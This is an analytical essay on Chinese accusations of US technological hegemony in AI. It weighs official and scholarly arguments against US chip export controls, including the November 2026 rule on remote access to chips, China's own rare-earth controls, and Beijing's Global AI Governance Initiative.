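# The Chinese critique of US technological hegemony in AI governance

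## What Chinese officials and scholars mean by technological hegemony

Chinese officials and scholars use the term "technological hegemony" (科技霸权) to accuse the United States of using its lead in advanced technology to hold back and control other countries. Artificial intelligence has become central to this accusation. American companies design the chips most used to train large AI models, and they receive most of the world's spending on cloud computing. Since 2022 the US government has also restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. US officials cite national security, which Chinese officials call a pretext for keeping the US lead. The dispute is partly about who gets to shape AI governance, meaning the rules, standards and institutions through which states try to steer AI.

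A broader version of the charge, digital hegemony (数字霸权), adds platforms, data and technical standards to the list. *Digital Hegemony*, Chen's dictionary entry for the China Media Project, traces the phrase's first use in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, to January 2015. It was commenting on a European antitrust investigation of Google, and it already linked the company to American power, urging Europeans to defend themselves or end up as "slaves" of the United States. The newspaper's tone hardened in 2019, after the US government blacklisted the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

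### The word 霸权

"Hegemony" is a milder word than the Chinese 霸权 (*baquan*). Western scholars of international relations mostly use it to describe how much power a state has. Nordin, in *Hegemony in Chinese?* (2014), starts from Robert Gilpin's definition, the leadership of one state over the others in the system. Hegemonic stability theorists went further and argued that the United States could act as a "benevolent despot", supplying institutions that benefit everyone. Robert Cox used the word to mean a dominance of values and ideas. Gilpin's definition leaves open whether a given hegemony is good or bad, but the character 霸 is hard to use neutrally because it appears in words for seizing by force, aggressiveness and despotic conduct. Nordin concludes that it denotes coercive and immoral leadership.

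Mao Zedong accused both superpowers of hegemonism, and Deng Xiaoping took the accusation to the UN General Assembly in April 1974. In Small Wars Journal's *Hegemony and the Chinese Grand Strategy* (2026), the student Musa Fareed compares that speech with Xi Jinping's address to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization in September 2025 and finds the same call to combat hegemonism. Fareed explains the continuity by saying that the party looks more at the kind of power a state has than at the amount. In this view, a state becomes a hegemon when it forces others to act against their interests, so a state that builds up other countries' capacities is not one, no matter how strong it grows.

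This meaning of hegemony explains how China can promise never to seek it even as it becomes powerful, a promise that otherwise sounds odd in English. The promise concerns conduct, so China could become the most powerful country without breaking it. This meaning also makes it hard to accuse China of hegemony in return, since Chinese officials decide for themselves whether China's own conduct counts as coercion. Nordin is sceptical for a related reason, arguing that Chinese alternatives to hegemony, such as the "humane authority" of the international relations scholar Yan Xuetong, keep the hierarchy their proponents object to and put a better-behaved state at the top.

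Academic usage is looser than official usage. In Yan's typology, as *Reconceptualizing International Order* summarises it, a 霸权 is a leader that others can trust but that applies a double standard, which falls short of tyranny. Li Wei (2023), in *美国霸权及其秩序的未来* ("The Future of US Hegemony and Its Order"), uses the word almost neutrally to mean control over the global system in six fields, from the military to ideas, and thinks the foundations of US hegemony are eroding. Wu and Shen (2025), in *被围困的全球化* ("Globalization Besieged"), come closest to the official charge. They define technological hegemonism as an established technological power obstructing its competitors, so a country does nothing wrong merely by being ahead.

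Leadership is a different concept from hegemony. In *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, Fang and Zhang (2025) define it as a relationship in which one state sets rules and standards and others choose to follow. They note that Usain Bolt was ahead of every other sprinter, but his competitors did not regard him as their leader. By this test, they count the United States as a "system leader" in AI that supplies public goods, including TensorFlow and PyTorch, free software tools that developers everywhere use to build models. Both scholars work at universities in Beijing, and their account of the American position is nearly the opposite of the Foreign Ministry's.

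### The Foreign Ministry's four charges

The ministry set out its argument in a February 2023 report, whose English text appeared in China Daily as *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023). The Chinese title, given in Kekenet's bilingual text, *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), is the blunter 美国的霸权霸道霸凌及其危害, whose three words built on 霸 mean hegemony, overbearing conduct and bullying. The fourth of the report's five chapters covers technology, under the heading "Monopoly and Suppression". That chapter mentions AI only once, in a list of technologies under US control, so the ministry had worked out the structure of its argument before AI became its chief example.

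The first charge concerns intellectual property. The ministry says that in 1994 the United States pushed through TRIPS, the world trade agreement on patents and copyrights, forcing American standards on countries too weak to resist, and that it now draws excessive profits as a result. This kind of complaint has a Marxist theory behind it. In *知识垄断是当代资本主义的重要特征* ("Knowledge Monopoly Is an Important Feature of Contemporary Capitalism"), Li Yan argues that multinational companies monopolise the knowledge at the core of production, which lets them take the surplus and dictate terms to everyone who does the rest of the work.

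The ministry gives the most space to the suppression of rivals. It lists the US ban on Huawei products, the cutoff of the company's chips and operating systems, and the detention of its finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, in Canada for nearly three years. It also counts more than 1,000 Chinese companies on US sanction lists and cites visa limits on Chinese students and US lobbying of the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chip exports. Few dispute that the US government did most of these things, but its motives are contested. The ministry argues that American officials overstretch national security (泛安全化) by treating ordinary trade as a threat.

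Its third charge is that the United States builds "small blocs" on technology and labels them democratic. Its examples are a 32-country conference on 5G networks in Prague in May 2019 and the "5G clean path" that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced in April 2020. The ministry says the United States coerced other countries into excluding Huawei. According to Fang and Zhang, however, Britain, Australia and Canada restricted the company because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. If that fear was real, these governments had their own reason to act, though US pressure may also have influenced them.

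The chapter's last complaint is about surveillance. The ministry calls the United States an "empire of hackers" and notes that it eavesdropped on allied leaders, including Angela Merkel and several French presidents. This complaint is serious but somewhat different from the others, because spying on Merkel did not hold back German technology. It belongs in the chapter because a country whose companies run the networks has unusual opportunities to eavesdrop on them.

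### Did the United States break Japan's chip industry?

The ministry cites Japan as its main precedent. In its telling, US officials investigated Japanese trade practices in the 1980s, warned that they might brand the country an unfair trader, and used punitive tariffs to make it accept an agreement on semiconductors. Japanese chipmakers then lost most of their business to American ones, the ministry says, and their share of the market dropped from 50 percent to 10 percent. If this account is right, the United States suppresses any technological rival, even an ally, and China is the latest target.

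The two percentages are accurate. *Japanese Semiconductor Industry's Collaboration with Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Lim and Lam, 2023) puts Japan's share above 50 percent in 1988 and at 10 percent in 2019. But the dates fit poorly with the claim that the agreement ruined Japanese companies. Japan's share was 48 percent when the two governments signed it in 1986, according to *Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025). Japanese companies were still at their peak two years later, and their decline took three decades, much longer than the agreement lasted. Its price rules for third countries ended in 1988 and those for the US market in 1991, and the remainder was due to expire in July 1996, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*.

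The ministry also puts the tariffs at the wrong point in the dispute. *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996) dates them to April 1987, when President Reagan put 100 percent duties on $300 million of Japanese goods because he thought Japan was failing to honour a deal it had already signed. Japan had signed that deal under coercion, but the pressure came from approaching antidumping penalties (duties on goods sold abroad too cheaply) and the threat of further sanctions.

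Under the 1986 semiconductor agreement with the United States, Japan promised to stop its companies from selling memory chips below minimum prices. The only way Japan's trade ministry knew to raise prices was to press companies to export less. Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips, so they received the higher prices and by some reports made $1.2 billion in profit in 1988 on a single type of chip. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) concludes that the price floor hurt American industrial interests more than Japanese ones, because computer makers outside Japan had to pay the higher prices. Most American chip companies had already left the memory business and did not return. They recovered by making microprocessors and specialised chips, and Irwin thinks the agreement had little to do with that recovery.

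The Chinese account still has some truth. A secret side letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. Their share reached 20.2 percent at the end of 1992, probably helped by pressure from Japan's trade ministry. The high prices also drew in South Korean companies, which the restraints did not cover. Negrine and colleagues argue that this is how Samsung and others took the memory market from Japan, while a rising yen reduced the profits Japanese companies needed for investment. But they also blame Japanese companies' slow response when chip design and manufacturing split into separate businesses, a change that the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan lists among the causes.

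In April 2022, ten months before the ministry's report, the Japanese Communist lawmaker Tamura Tomoko made the same claim, telling a parliamentary committee that the agreement had brought down Japan's chip industry, according to Japan Press Weekly's *US pressure leads to downfall of Japan's semiconductor industry* (2022). The economic histories support a weaker claim, that American pressure was one of several causes and that Korean firms gained the most in memory chips. The case is also a poor guide to the present, because in 1986 the United States made Japan charge more for its chips, whereas today it refuses to sell China the best chips.

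### Cai Cuihong's four pillars

By 2026 the argument had become more systematic. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University's Center for American Studies, wrote an article on breaking digital hegemony for *Qiushi*, the party's flagship journal. The newsletter Tracking People's Daily translated it in full as *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*. Cai's earlier work addressed motive. In *美国对华科技竞争"战争化"策略* ("The 'Warfare' Strategy in US Technology Competition with China"), Cai and Wang (2025) traced US policy to panic at the closing gap with China. The *Qiushi* article focuses more on structure. In it, Cai defines digital hegemony as a few countries turning digital capabilities into a systemic force for dominating the global order, and argues that US hegemony rests on four pillars that strengthen one another.

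Cai begins with key technologies and goes through them layer by layer. Qualcomm's chips connect phones, and SpaceX's Starlink satellites reach places that ordinary networks do not. Nvidia supplies the processors for large language models, and American companies control the software that engineers use to design chips. The Android, Apple and Windows operating systems form the layer above the hardware, and AI developers form the top layer. Cai describes the developers' position less strongly than Nvidia's, writing that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft keep "strong influence" while Nvidia "dominates".

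Platforms, the second pillar, carry this superiority into foreign markets. Google and Facebook decide what people see. Apple, Google and Amazon control the app stores and marketplaces where developers and merchants reach customers, and charge those sellers commission. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 63 percent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. These services collect data from every user, and data is the third pillar. More data improves the algorithms, which keep users on the platform, where they produce data that improves the underlying technology further.

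Rules and standards, the fourth pillar, keep the arrangement in place. Cai says American negotiators at the World Trade Organization have pushed for free flows of data across borders, a ban on requirements to store data locally, and protection of source code, all of which suit companies that already operate worldwide. The same rules provide the terms for describing American preferences as "open and free" and other countries' digital sovereignty (their claim to choose their own technology, rules and partners) as a "trade barrier".

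This account plausibly explains why large platforms tend to get larger, but it is weaker on the role of the state. Cai's evidence that company data turns into national power is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. By her own description, the act deals with cybersecurity information and emergency coordination, which are a small part of what Google or Amazon holds. Also, if the four pillars reinforced one another without a break, the American lead should keep growing, yet Cai said in an August 2026 interview, Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), that the gap between Chinese and American models is narrowing.

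From the pillars Cai derives five harms:

- Other countries lose digital sovereignty. American pressure narrows their choices on data and platform rules, and dependence on American systems then weakens their practical control.
- The development gap widens, because export controls delay poorer countries' attempts to catch up, profits flow to American platforms, and local companies stay stuck in low-value work.
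- Trust between states declines. Once governments treat chips and cloud services as strategic assets, ordinary cooperation looks like a risk and everyone spends more on defence.
- Global governance tilts towards rich countries, whose concerns, AI safety among them, get priority over developing countries' demands for a say in the rules and help in building capacity.
- Western values become the default online, and platform rules and rankings make other countries' accounts of themselves harder to find.

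Some of these harms are more plausible than others. A government that keeps its records on a foreign company's servers has given up some control, whatever that company intends. But Cai names no country that has suffered any of the five harms and gives no figures for them. The cloud-spending share is the only statistic in the article. The fourth harm also needs an argument she does not make, since a dangerous AI system would presumably be dangerous in poor countries too.

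Other Chinese scholars rely less heavily than Cai on the market power of private platforms to explain American power. In *The US Strategy to Maintain Hegemony and the Future of China-US Relations*, Zhao (2023) treats it as something the United States has to keep repairing. Zhao describes a "hegemonic renewal" under President Biden on three fronts: material power, through industrial policy such as $52.7 billion for domestic chips; network power, through a lattice of alliances; and ideological power, through the appeal of American democracy. Ideological power was weak, and Zhao thought the aims conflicted, with supply-chain policy feeding inflation. In *联盟与枢纽* ("Alliances and Hubs"), Tang Xinhua (2023) argues that the United States and its partners are turning supply chains from an open network into a hierarchy with a few controlling hubs.

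Shen Yi and Gong Yunmu (2023), in *技术权威与数字时代的国际技术竞争* ("Technological Authority and International Technology Competition in the Digital Age"), are even further from the official picture. They study mobile communications and describe a "technological authority" in which one country steers how a technology develops, others follow voluntarily, and leaving becomes difficult. This authority rests on neither coercion nor the exchange of favours. Their account looks much like Cai's fourth pillar, except that it does not cast the leading country as a villain.

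### One actor or many?

The article's English translator admires its force but objects that Cai makes no real distinction between the interests of American companies and those of the American state. She treats the link between them as "frictionless and total". The translator suspects that this is mirror-imaging, in which a Chinese scholar assumes another country works the way China does. The US government's recent conflicts with Nvidia and the AI developer Anthropic are evidence against her view. The translator does concede that the US government has used its companies' dominance for political ends, and that at least one prominent American technology executive has declared that Silicon Valley's engineers have a duty to help defend the nation.

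In the August interview, Cai describes the relationship between Washington and Silicon Valley as one of mutual dependence and mutual constraint, and calls its conflicts "plain". Nvidia wants to keep selling less powerful chips to China, while Anthropic supports strict controls and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has argued against banning Chinese models. Within the government, the Defense Department is inclined to restrict early, while the Commerce Department worries about lost markets. Despite these differences, Cai sees one stable point of agreement, that China is the most important competitor the United States faces in AI.

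The two texts together make it hard to believe in a single American actor with a single plan. A weaker version of the thesis still holds. Even if companies pursue profit and departments quarrel, a country that depends on American chips and cloud services will be just as exposed when the US government does decide to act. Li Yan's Marxist account already takes this form, with multinational companies as the main agents and the state supporting them. But the weaker version does not let Cai treat every commission that Apple charges as part of an intentional "digital hegemony strategy", as the *Qiushi* article does.

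Cai's two texts also differ in vocabulary. The article in *Qiushi*, a journal for party officials and policy thinkers, is organised around "hegemony", while the English transcript of the interview does not contain the word. The Foreign Ministry has used it for foreign readers, though, in the title of a report published in English. Xi tends to make the accusation in more general terms when he speaks as a diplomat. He called for opposition to "hegemonism" at the 2025 Shanghai Cooperation Organization meeting, and in a joint statement in February 2022 he and Vladimir Putin condemned "attempts at hegemony" through exclusive blocs, a passage that Chen reads as a clear reference to the United States.

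## The case against US controls on AI chips

US controls on AI chips give the Chinese critique its strongest example, because the American government is openly using an American lead to limit what another country can build. Training a large AI model takes so many multiplications that developers divide them among thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A developer with fewer or slower chips must train a smaller model, wait longer, or run fewer of the experiments that lead to the next model. It also needs additional chips to run the finished model for users. Good engineering lets a developer do more with a limited supply of chips, but it cannot replace them. Because Nvidia designs most of the best chips, the US government can constrain developers all over the world by regulating one American company.

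### From one company to the world market

In the Guancha.cn interview, Cai Cuihong divides the history of these controls into three stages. Trump's first administration acted against particular companies and transactions. Its best-known step came in May 2019, when the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with American goods or technology without a licence. AI was then one strategic technology among several. Cai thinks the larger change was that American officials began to treat Chinese technology as a security problem rather than a trade problem.

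The Biden administration targeted the whole production chain for frontier AI. According to Cai, its officials focused on what limits a technology's capability, rather than on who might obtain it, as the first Trump administration had. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips and of computers containing them. It also required licences for goods going to Chinese supercomputers or chip production, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. As a result, China could no longer freely buy the best chips or the equipment to make its own.

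Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits for Chinese customers. A year later the bureau changed the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From November 2023, companies headquartered in China also needed a licence for chips going to their operations in other countries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data, and clarified its controls on the keys that unlock software tools. Biden's officials called their approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies. Cai objects that the yard kept growing. The controls did expand, although some of the additions closed loopholes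 in earlier rules.

Cai's third stage is the second Trump term, in which she sees a contest over whose technology the rest of the world adopts. Her main evidence is America's AI Action Plan of 2025, which calls for exporting the full American "stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to allies and partners.

The stages are less distinct than this suggests, because Biden's last chip rule was already global. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes how the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended controls on chips and added controls on model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model. The rule would have sorted countries into three tiers. Kharon reported that Trump's officials abandoned it that May, complaining that it downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

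In January 2026 US officials loosened the controls on China itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), licence applications for certain chips are judged case by case rather than presumptively refused. The conditions are strict. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and the Chinese buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the government raised tariffs on the same class of chips in parallel. This episode supports Cai's description of Trump's second-term policy as transactional. It fits poorly with both the idea of a steadily tightening plan to suppress China and the idea that these chips are too dangerous to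 sell.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in other countries, which US policy allowed. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley Rein, 2026) traces this policy to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its regulations did not cover providing cloud computing. The bureau repeated this view in 2014.

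The rental business became very large. Reuters reviewed internal records of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips, and found about $13.3 billion in AI computing deals in 2024 and 2025. That total includes deposits and loans. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), Alibaba's Singapore unit appears often in the records, with agreements for systems built on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and for computing capacity through 2028.

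On 16 November 2026 the bureau issued an interim final rule to close this route, and the rule took effect three days later. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the bureau said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said this was the first such case they had seen.

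Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) analyses the rule's text in detail. The main provision covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into such a data centre.

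"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. One Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. A small business renting a few dozen chips would fall below it, but any company training a frontier model would far exceed it.

Legally, the rule controls the chips, and it regulates renting only through them. If an operator bought chips for permitted customers and later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, that change of use can require a licence. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer across several sites. Nor can it rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made equipment with only a small share of American content. Operators that already serve such customers have 90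 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers the bureau's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments contestable.

A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whether or not the buyer has Chinese customers. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that an advanced chip made for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. It repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide scope of the "foreign direct product" rule, under which the United States claims control over advanced chips that other countries make with American technology.

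### China's four charges

China's Foreign and Commerce ministries both replied on 17 November. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it had "repeatedly overstretched the concept of national security" and was disrupting global supply chains. In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said Washington had "arbitrarily interfered in the normal trade" between Chinese and other companies, and threatened countermeasures if it persisted.

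Neither statement, as these outlets reported it, contains the word "hegemony", most likely because of the timing. ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported that Trump was due in Shenzhen within hours and was expected to meet Xi there that week.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security argues in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that, without the rule, Chinese companies could use remote computing to get round the existing limits on chip shipments. In earlier guidance, the bureau justified those limits on security grounds, describing Chinese use of advanced chips for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. The guidance adds that the bureau extended the controls beyond China because Chinese buyers were obtaining chips through other countries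 and using data centres there.

This partly answers the charge that the US stretches the idea of national security too far. Military planners do want AI chips, and an official reviewing a licence application cannot tell from the chip what it will compute. But the rule classifies customers by where they are headquartered, so it covers a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, whether or not anyone suspects it of military work. The drafters did try to spare some ordinary business, and Stan reports an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

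The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the controls in terms closer to Beijing's. It presents them as part of an economic and military struggle in which the US is trying to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power for frontier models, for both "military and civilian purposes". The firm does not speak for the US government, but it has no obvious reason to take China's side.

The Chinese term "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning American rules that bind companies abroad, accurately describes the data-centre provision. Nscale, a British company, rents Nvidia chips in Norway and Iceland to ByteDance, which once supplied 73 percent of its revenue. Nscale must now ask Washington for permission to continue, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). In its documents, the US government explains why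 it wants this reach and does not deny having it. The remaining dispute is over whether selling a chip entitles the seller's government to a say in who uses it years later.

The charge of economic coercion is more convincing for other countries than for China. The United States is refusing to supply China with chips, and the rule sets no condition that China could meet to regain access. A Malaysian company, however, now needs American permission to buy advanced chips for a data centre in Malaysia, while an American-owned competitor nearby does not. According to Stan, governments that tolerate evasion of the controls may face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

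US officials say they chose the five countries because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Megaspeed records show that Chinese companies could obtain a lot of Nvidia computing power through Singapore, but they also include the kind of capacity deals that the bureau's own opinions had allowed. The risk of diversion does not so easily justify penalizing whole countries. It is also awkward that the administration scrapped Biden's rule because it gave countries second-tier status, and has now given five countries a similar status.

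The charge that the controls disrupt supply chains is the easiest to check. By late November, lenders had slowed or paused financing for Asian data centres that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Four loans totalling $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, but nobody had reported a cancelled deal, according to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. The limits on serving Chinese customers are likely to be the main threat to Thailand's data centre plans, according to Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand's 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026). Singapore's government is reviewing the US rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

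The new rule is disrupting the trade in overseas computing power, and the American documents contain no answer to this charge. The scale of the disruption is uncertain after only a few weeks, and "global" is a strong word for what has happened so far. The earlier controls helped create this trade, since Chinese companies went abroad for computing power partly because they could not buy the chips at home.

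### Have the controls failed?

Critics often argue that the controls do not work, or that they backfire by pushing China to develop its own technology. The evidence for the first claim is better known. It centres on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cai thinks K3 shows that years of restrictions have not stopped Chinese models from approaching the frontier. She also points out that, according to K3's own technical report, the strongest American closed models are still ahead.

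K3 would be better evidence that the controls failed if Moonshot had managed without American chips, but the company depends on computing power overseas. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to reach 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas access. This is a forecast, and Moonshot may find ways to adapt, but it suggests that the company does not consider the controls harmless. Moonshot probably succeeded with K3 more because the old controls had gaps than because chips matter little.

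Chinese developers may also have made up for scarce chips through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, warns that the practice could undercut the chip controls. In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged distillation, China's Commerce Ministry called the American approach a double standard and a typical example of "AI hegemony". It said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that Chinese models had come out around the same time as the leading American ones, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry also made a counter-accusation, quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026): "Many US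 AI companies have distilled Chinese models". That may well be true, but the cases differ if the Americans used open-weight models, which their developers published for others to use, while the Chinese companies used closed services whose terms forbid training competitors. Similar release dates prove little, since a developer can distil an earlier version of a rival's model.

By November Chinese developers were losing access to both chips and American models. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in flagship models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5, to the new rule and to OpenAI and Anthropic blocking distillation of their models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* is even more pessimistic about the developers' prospects. Because both restrictions are tightening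 at once, it will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown comes from the chip controls alone.

Cai is cautious about the claim that the controls backfire. She argues that pressure can force improvement but does not do so automatically. She expects higher costs first, then a push to replace American products, and perhaps a jump in capability, but only after a long process. If Chinese companies duplicate one another's work or settle for inferior substitutes, she thinks the pressure could entrench the gap. She believes Washington most fears that further restrictions on Chinese models could turn a race to catch up with closed American models into a contest built around a worldwide open-source ecosystem, in which having the most capable model would matter less.

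Her caution also removes a tension from the Chinese case, since Beijing would have little reason to demand an end to controls that made China stronger. The evidence better supports the view that the controls seriously hinder Chinese developers but have not kept them far from the frontier.

### China's own export controls

The other empirical claim, that controls of this kind are distinctively American, is hard to defend because China also restricts exports of some rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a dispute over American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals.

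In October 2025 China's Commerce Ministry went further with Announcement No. 61, which required foreign companies to obtain a Chinese licence before exporting certain products made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 percent of the product's value. It also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, much as the American foreign direct product rule covers chips made abroad with American technology. The ministry would review applications case by case if they involved the most advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. It justified the rules on national security grounds.

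Chinese officials can fairly reply that they were responding to American pressure. The October announcement came ten days after the United States extended its restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies. Both governments soon suspended these measures, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) until 9 November 2026 and China until 10 November 2026. China kept the licences it had introduced in April.

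Retaliation may be easier to excuse than acting first, but it does not change how the measure works. A German company that needed Beijing's approval to sell a motor to a French customer would be in much the same position as Nscale. If long-arm jurisdiction is wrong in principle, China's version is wrong too. Justifying it as self-defence depends on whether each government's security fears are genuine, the same question that the charge of overstretching raised.

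Beijing has also considered limiting foreign access to Chinese AI models, according to press reports. In July, the Commerce Ministry cited nearly 200 American startups that had urged their government not to cut off Chinese open-source models. Limits imposed by Beijing would undercut that argument. They would have to apply mainly to future models, because Beijing cannot take back those already downloaded abroad.

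## The case against exclusive groups and Western standard-setting

On 17 October 2023 the US government announced tighter limits on the chips that companies could sell to China. The next day Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. The initiative was probably not a response to that particular rule, since such texts take more than a day to prepare, but its drafters already had a year of earlier controls to object to. The text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), runs to fewer than a thousand words. It restates most of the critique as principles that other governments could endorse, without using the word "hegemony".

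### What the initiative asks for

The central clause gives all countries "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. The mention of social systems matters most to China, because it rules out treating a country differently for being a one-party state. But a right to develop AI could mean that nobody may sabotage a country's own efforts, or that others must supply what those efforts need. The US chip controls violate the right more clearly on the second reading than on the first. On the most defensible reading, which lies between these two, no company has to sell chips to China, but a government should not stop one that wants to.

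The same paragraph opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". "Exclusive groups" is the formal English term for what Chinese officials call small circles (小圈子), and it is aimed at US efforts to build coalitions of democracies and allies. The wording covers only groups that aim to obstruct others, so it does not rule out ordinary groupings of countries. The Chinese original is narrower because it describes the obstruction as malicious (恶意), a word missing from the English.

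China also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain "through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". At the United Nations, "unilateral coercive measures" usually means sanctions that a state imposes without the Security Council's approval. Here the phrase refers to the chip controls, and "monopolies" refers to the American companies that make such controls effective. The rare-earth licences that China introduced in 2025 arguably fit the description too.

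Under the sovereignty clause, anyone who provides AI products abroad should obey local law and should not use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social order". American platforms and model developers are the obvious targets, although a Chinese company selling a chatbot in Kenya would have the same duty. The clause equally protects a government that wants its citizens' data kept at home and one that wants a foreign chatbot to censor its critics.

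Much of the rest of the initiative would be familiar to policymakers in Brussels or London. China calls for testing AI systems according to their level of risk, and the European Union was then negotiating a law that also sorted them by risk. China also calls for systems that people can review and trace, protection of personal data, and efforts to keep AI away from terrorists. It wants AI to remain "always" under human control and asks major powers to be prudent about military uses. The initiative lacks detail, however, and names no tests or body to carry them out. Western governments could accept nearly all the safety provisions, but they could not endorse the whole text without accepting its complaints about their own policies.

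### Rules from small circles

The argument against small circles is mainly about legitimacy. AI will affect every country, but a few rich ones write the rules. Other countries have no vote but end up living under those rules, because their companies want to sell in rich markets and their governments buy technology built to rich countries' specifications. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, says that taking part in AI governance should not be "a privilege granted by a handful of countries".

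There is good independent evidence for the critique's premise that many countries have no part in major AI governance initiatives. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, looked at seven prominent initiatives from outside the United Nations. Only the G7 members had joined all seven, and 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had joined none. China had joined at least one, so this part of the case is stronger coming from a country that had joined none, such as Zambia.

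A voluntary text written by an exclusive group can turn into an obligation for outsiders. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted principles for trustworthy AI, covering matters such as transparency, robustness and accountability. China had no vote. A month later the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. The OECD's definition of an AI system later shaped the one in the EU's AI Act, which binds Chinese companies selling AI in Europe. However, the OECD did not impose that obligation, and China had accepted much the same principles in the G20 without apparent difficulty.

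The G7's Hiroshima process is less vulnerable to the complaint. On 30 October 2023, less than two weeks after Xi's announcement, the G7 published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code's measures include looking for dangerous capabilities, reporting systems' limits and helping users to recognise AI-generated content. Most of the leading developers outside China were in G7 countries, so these governments were mostly asking their own companies for restraint. Dozens of other governments have joined a "Friends Group" since it opened in May 2024, but the G7 had already settled the text, so they were supporting rules they had not helped to write.

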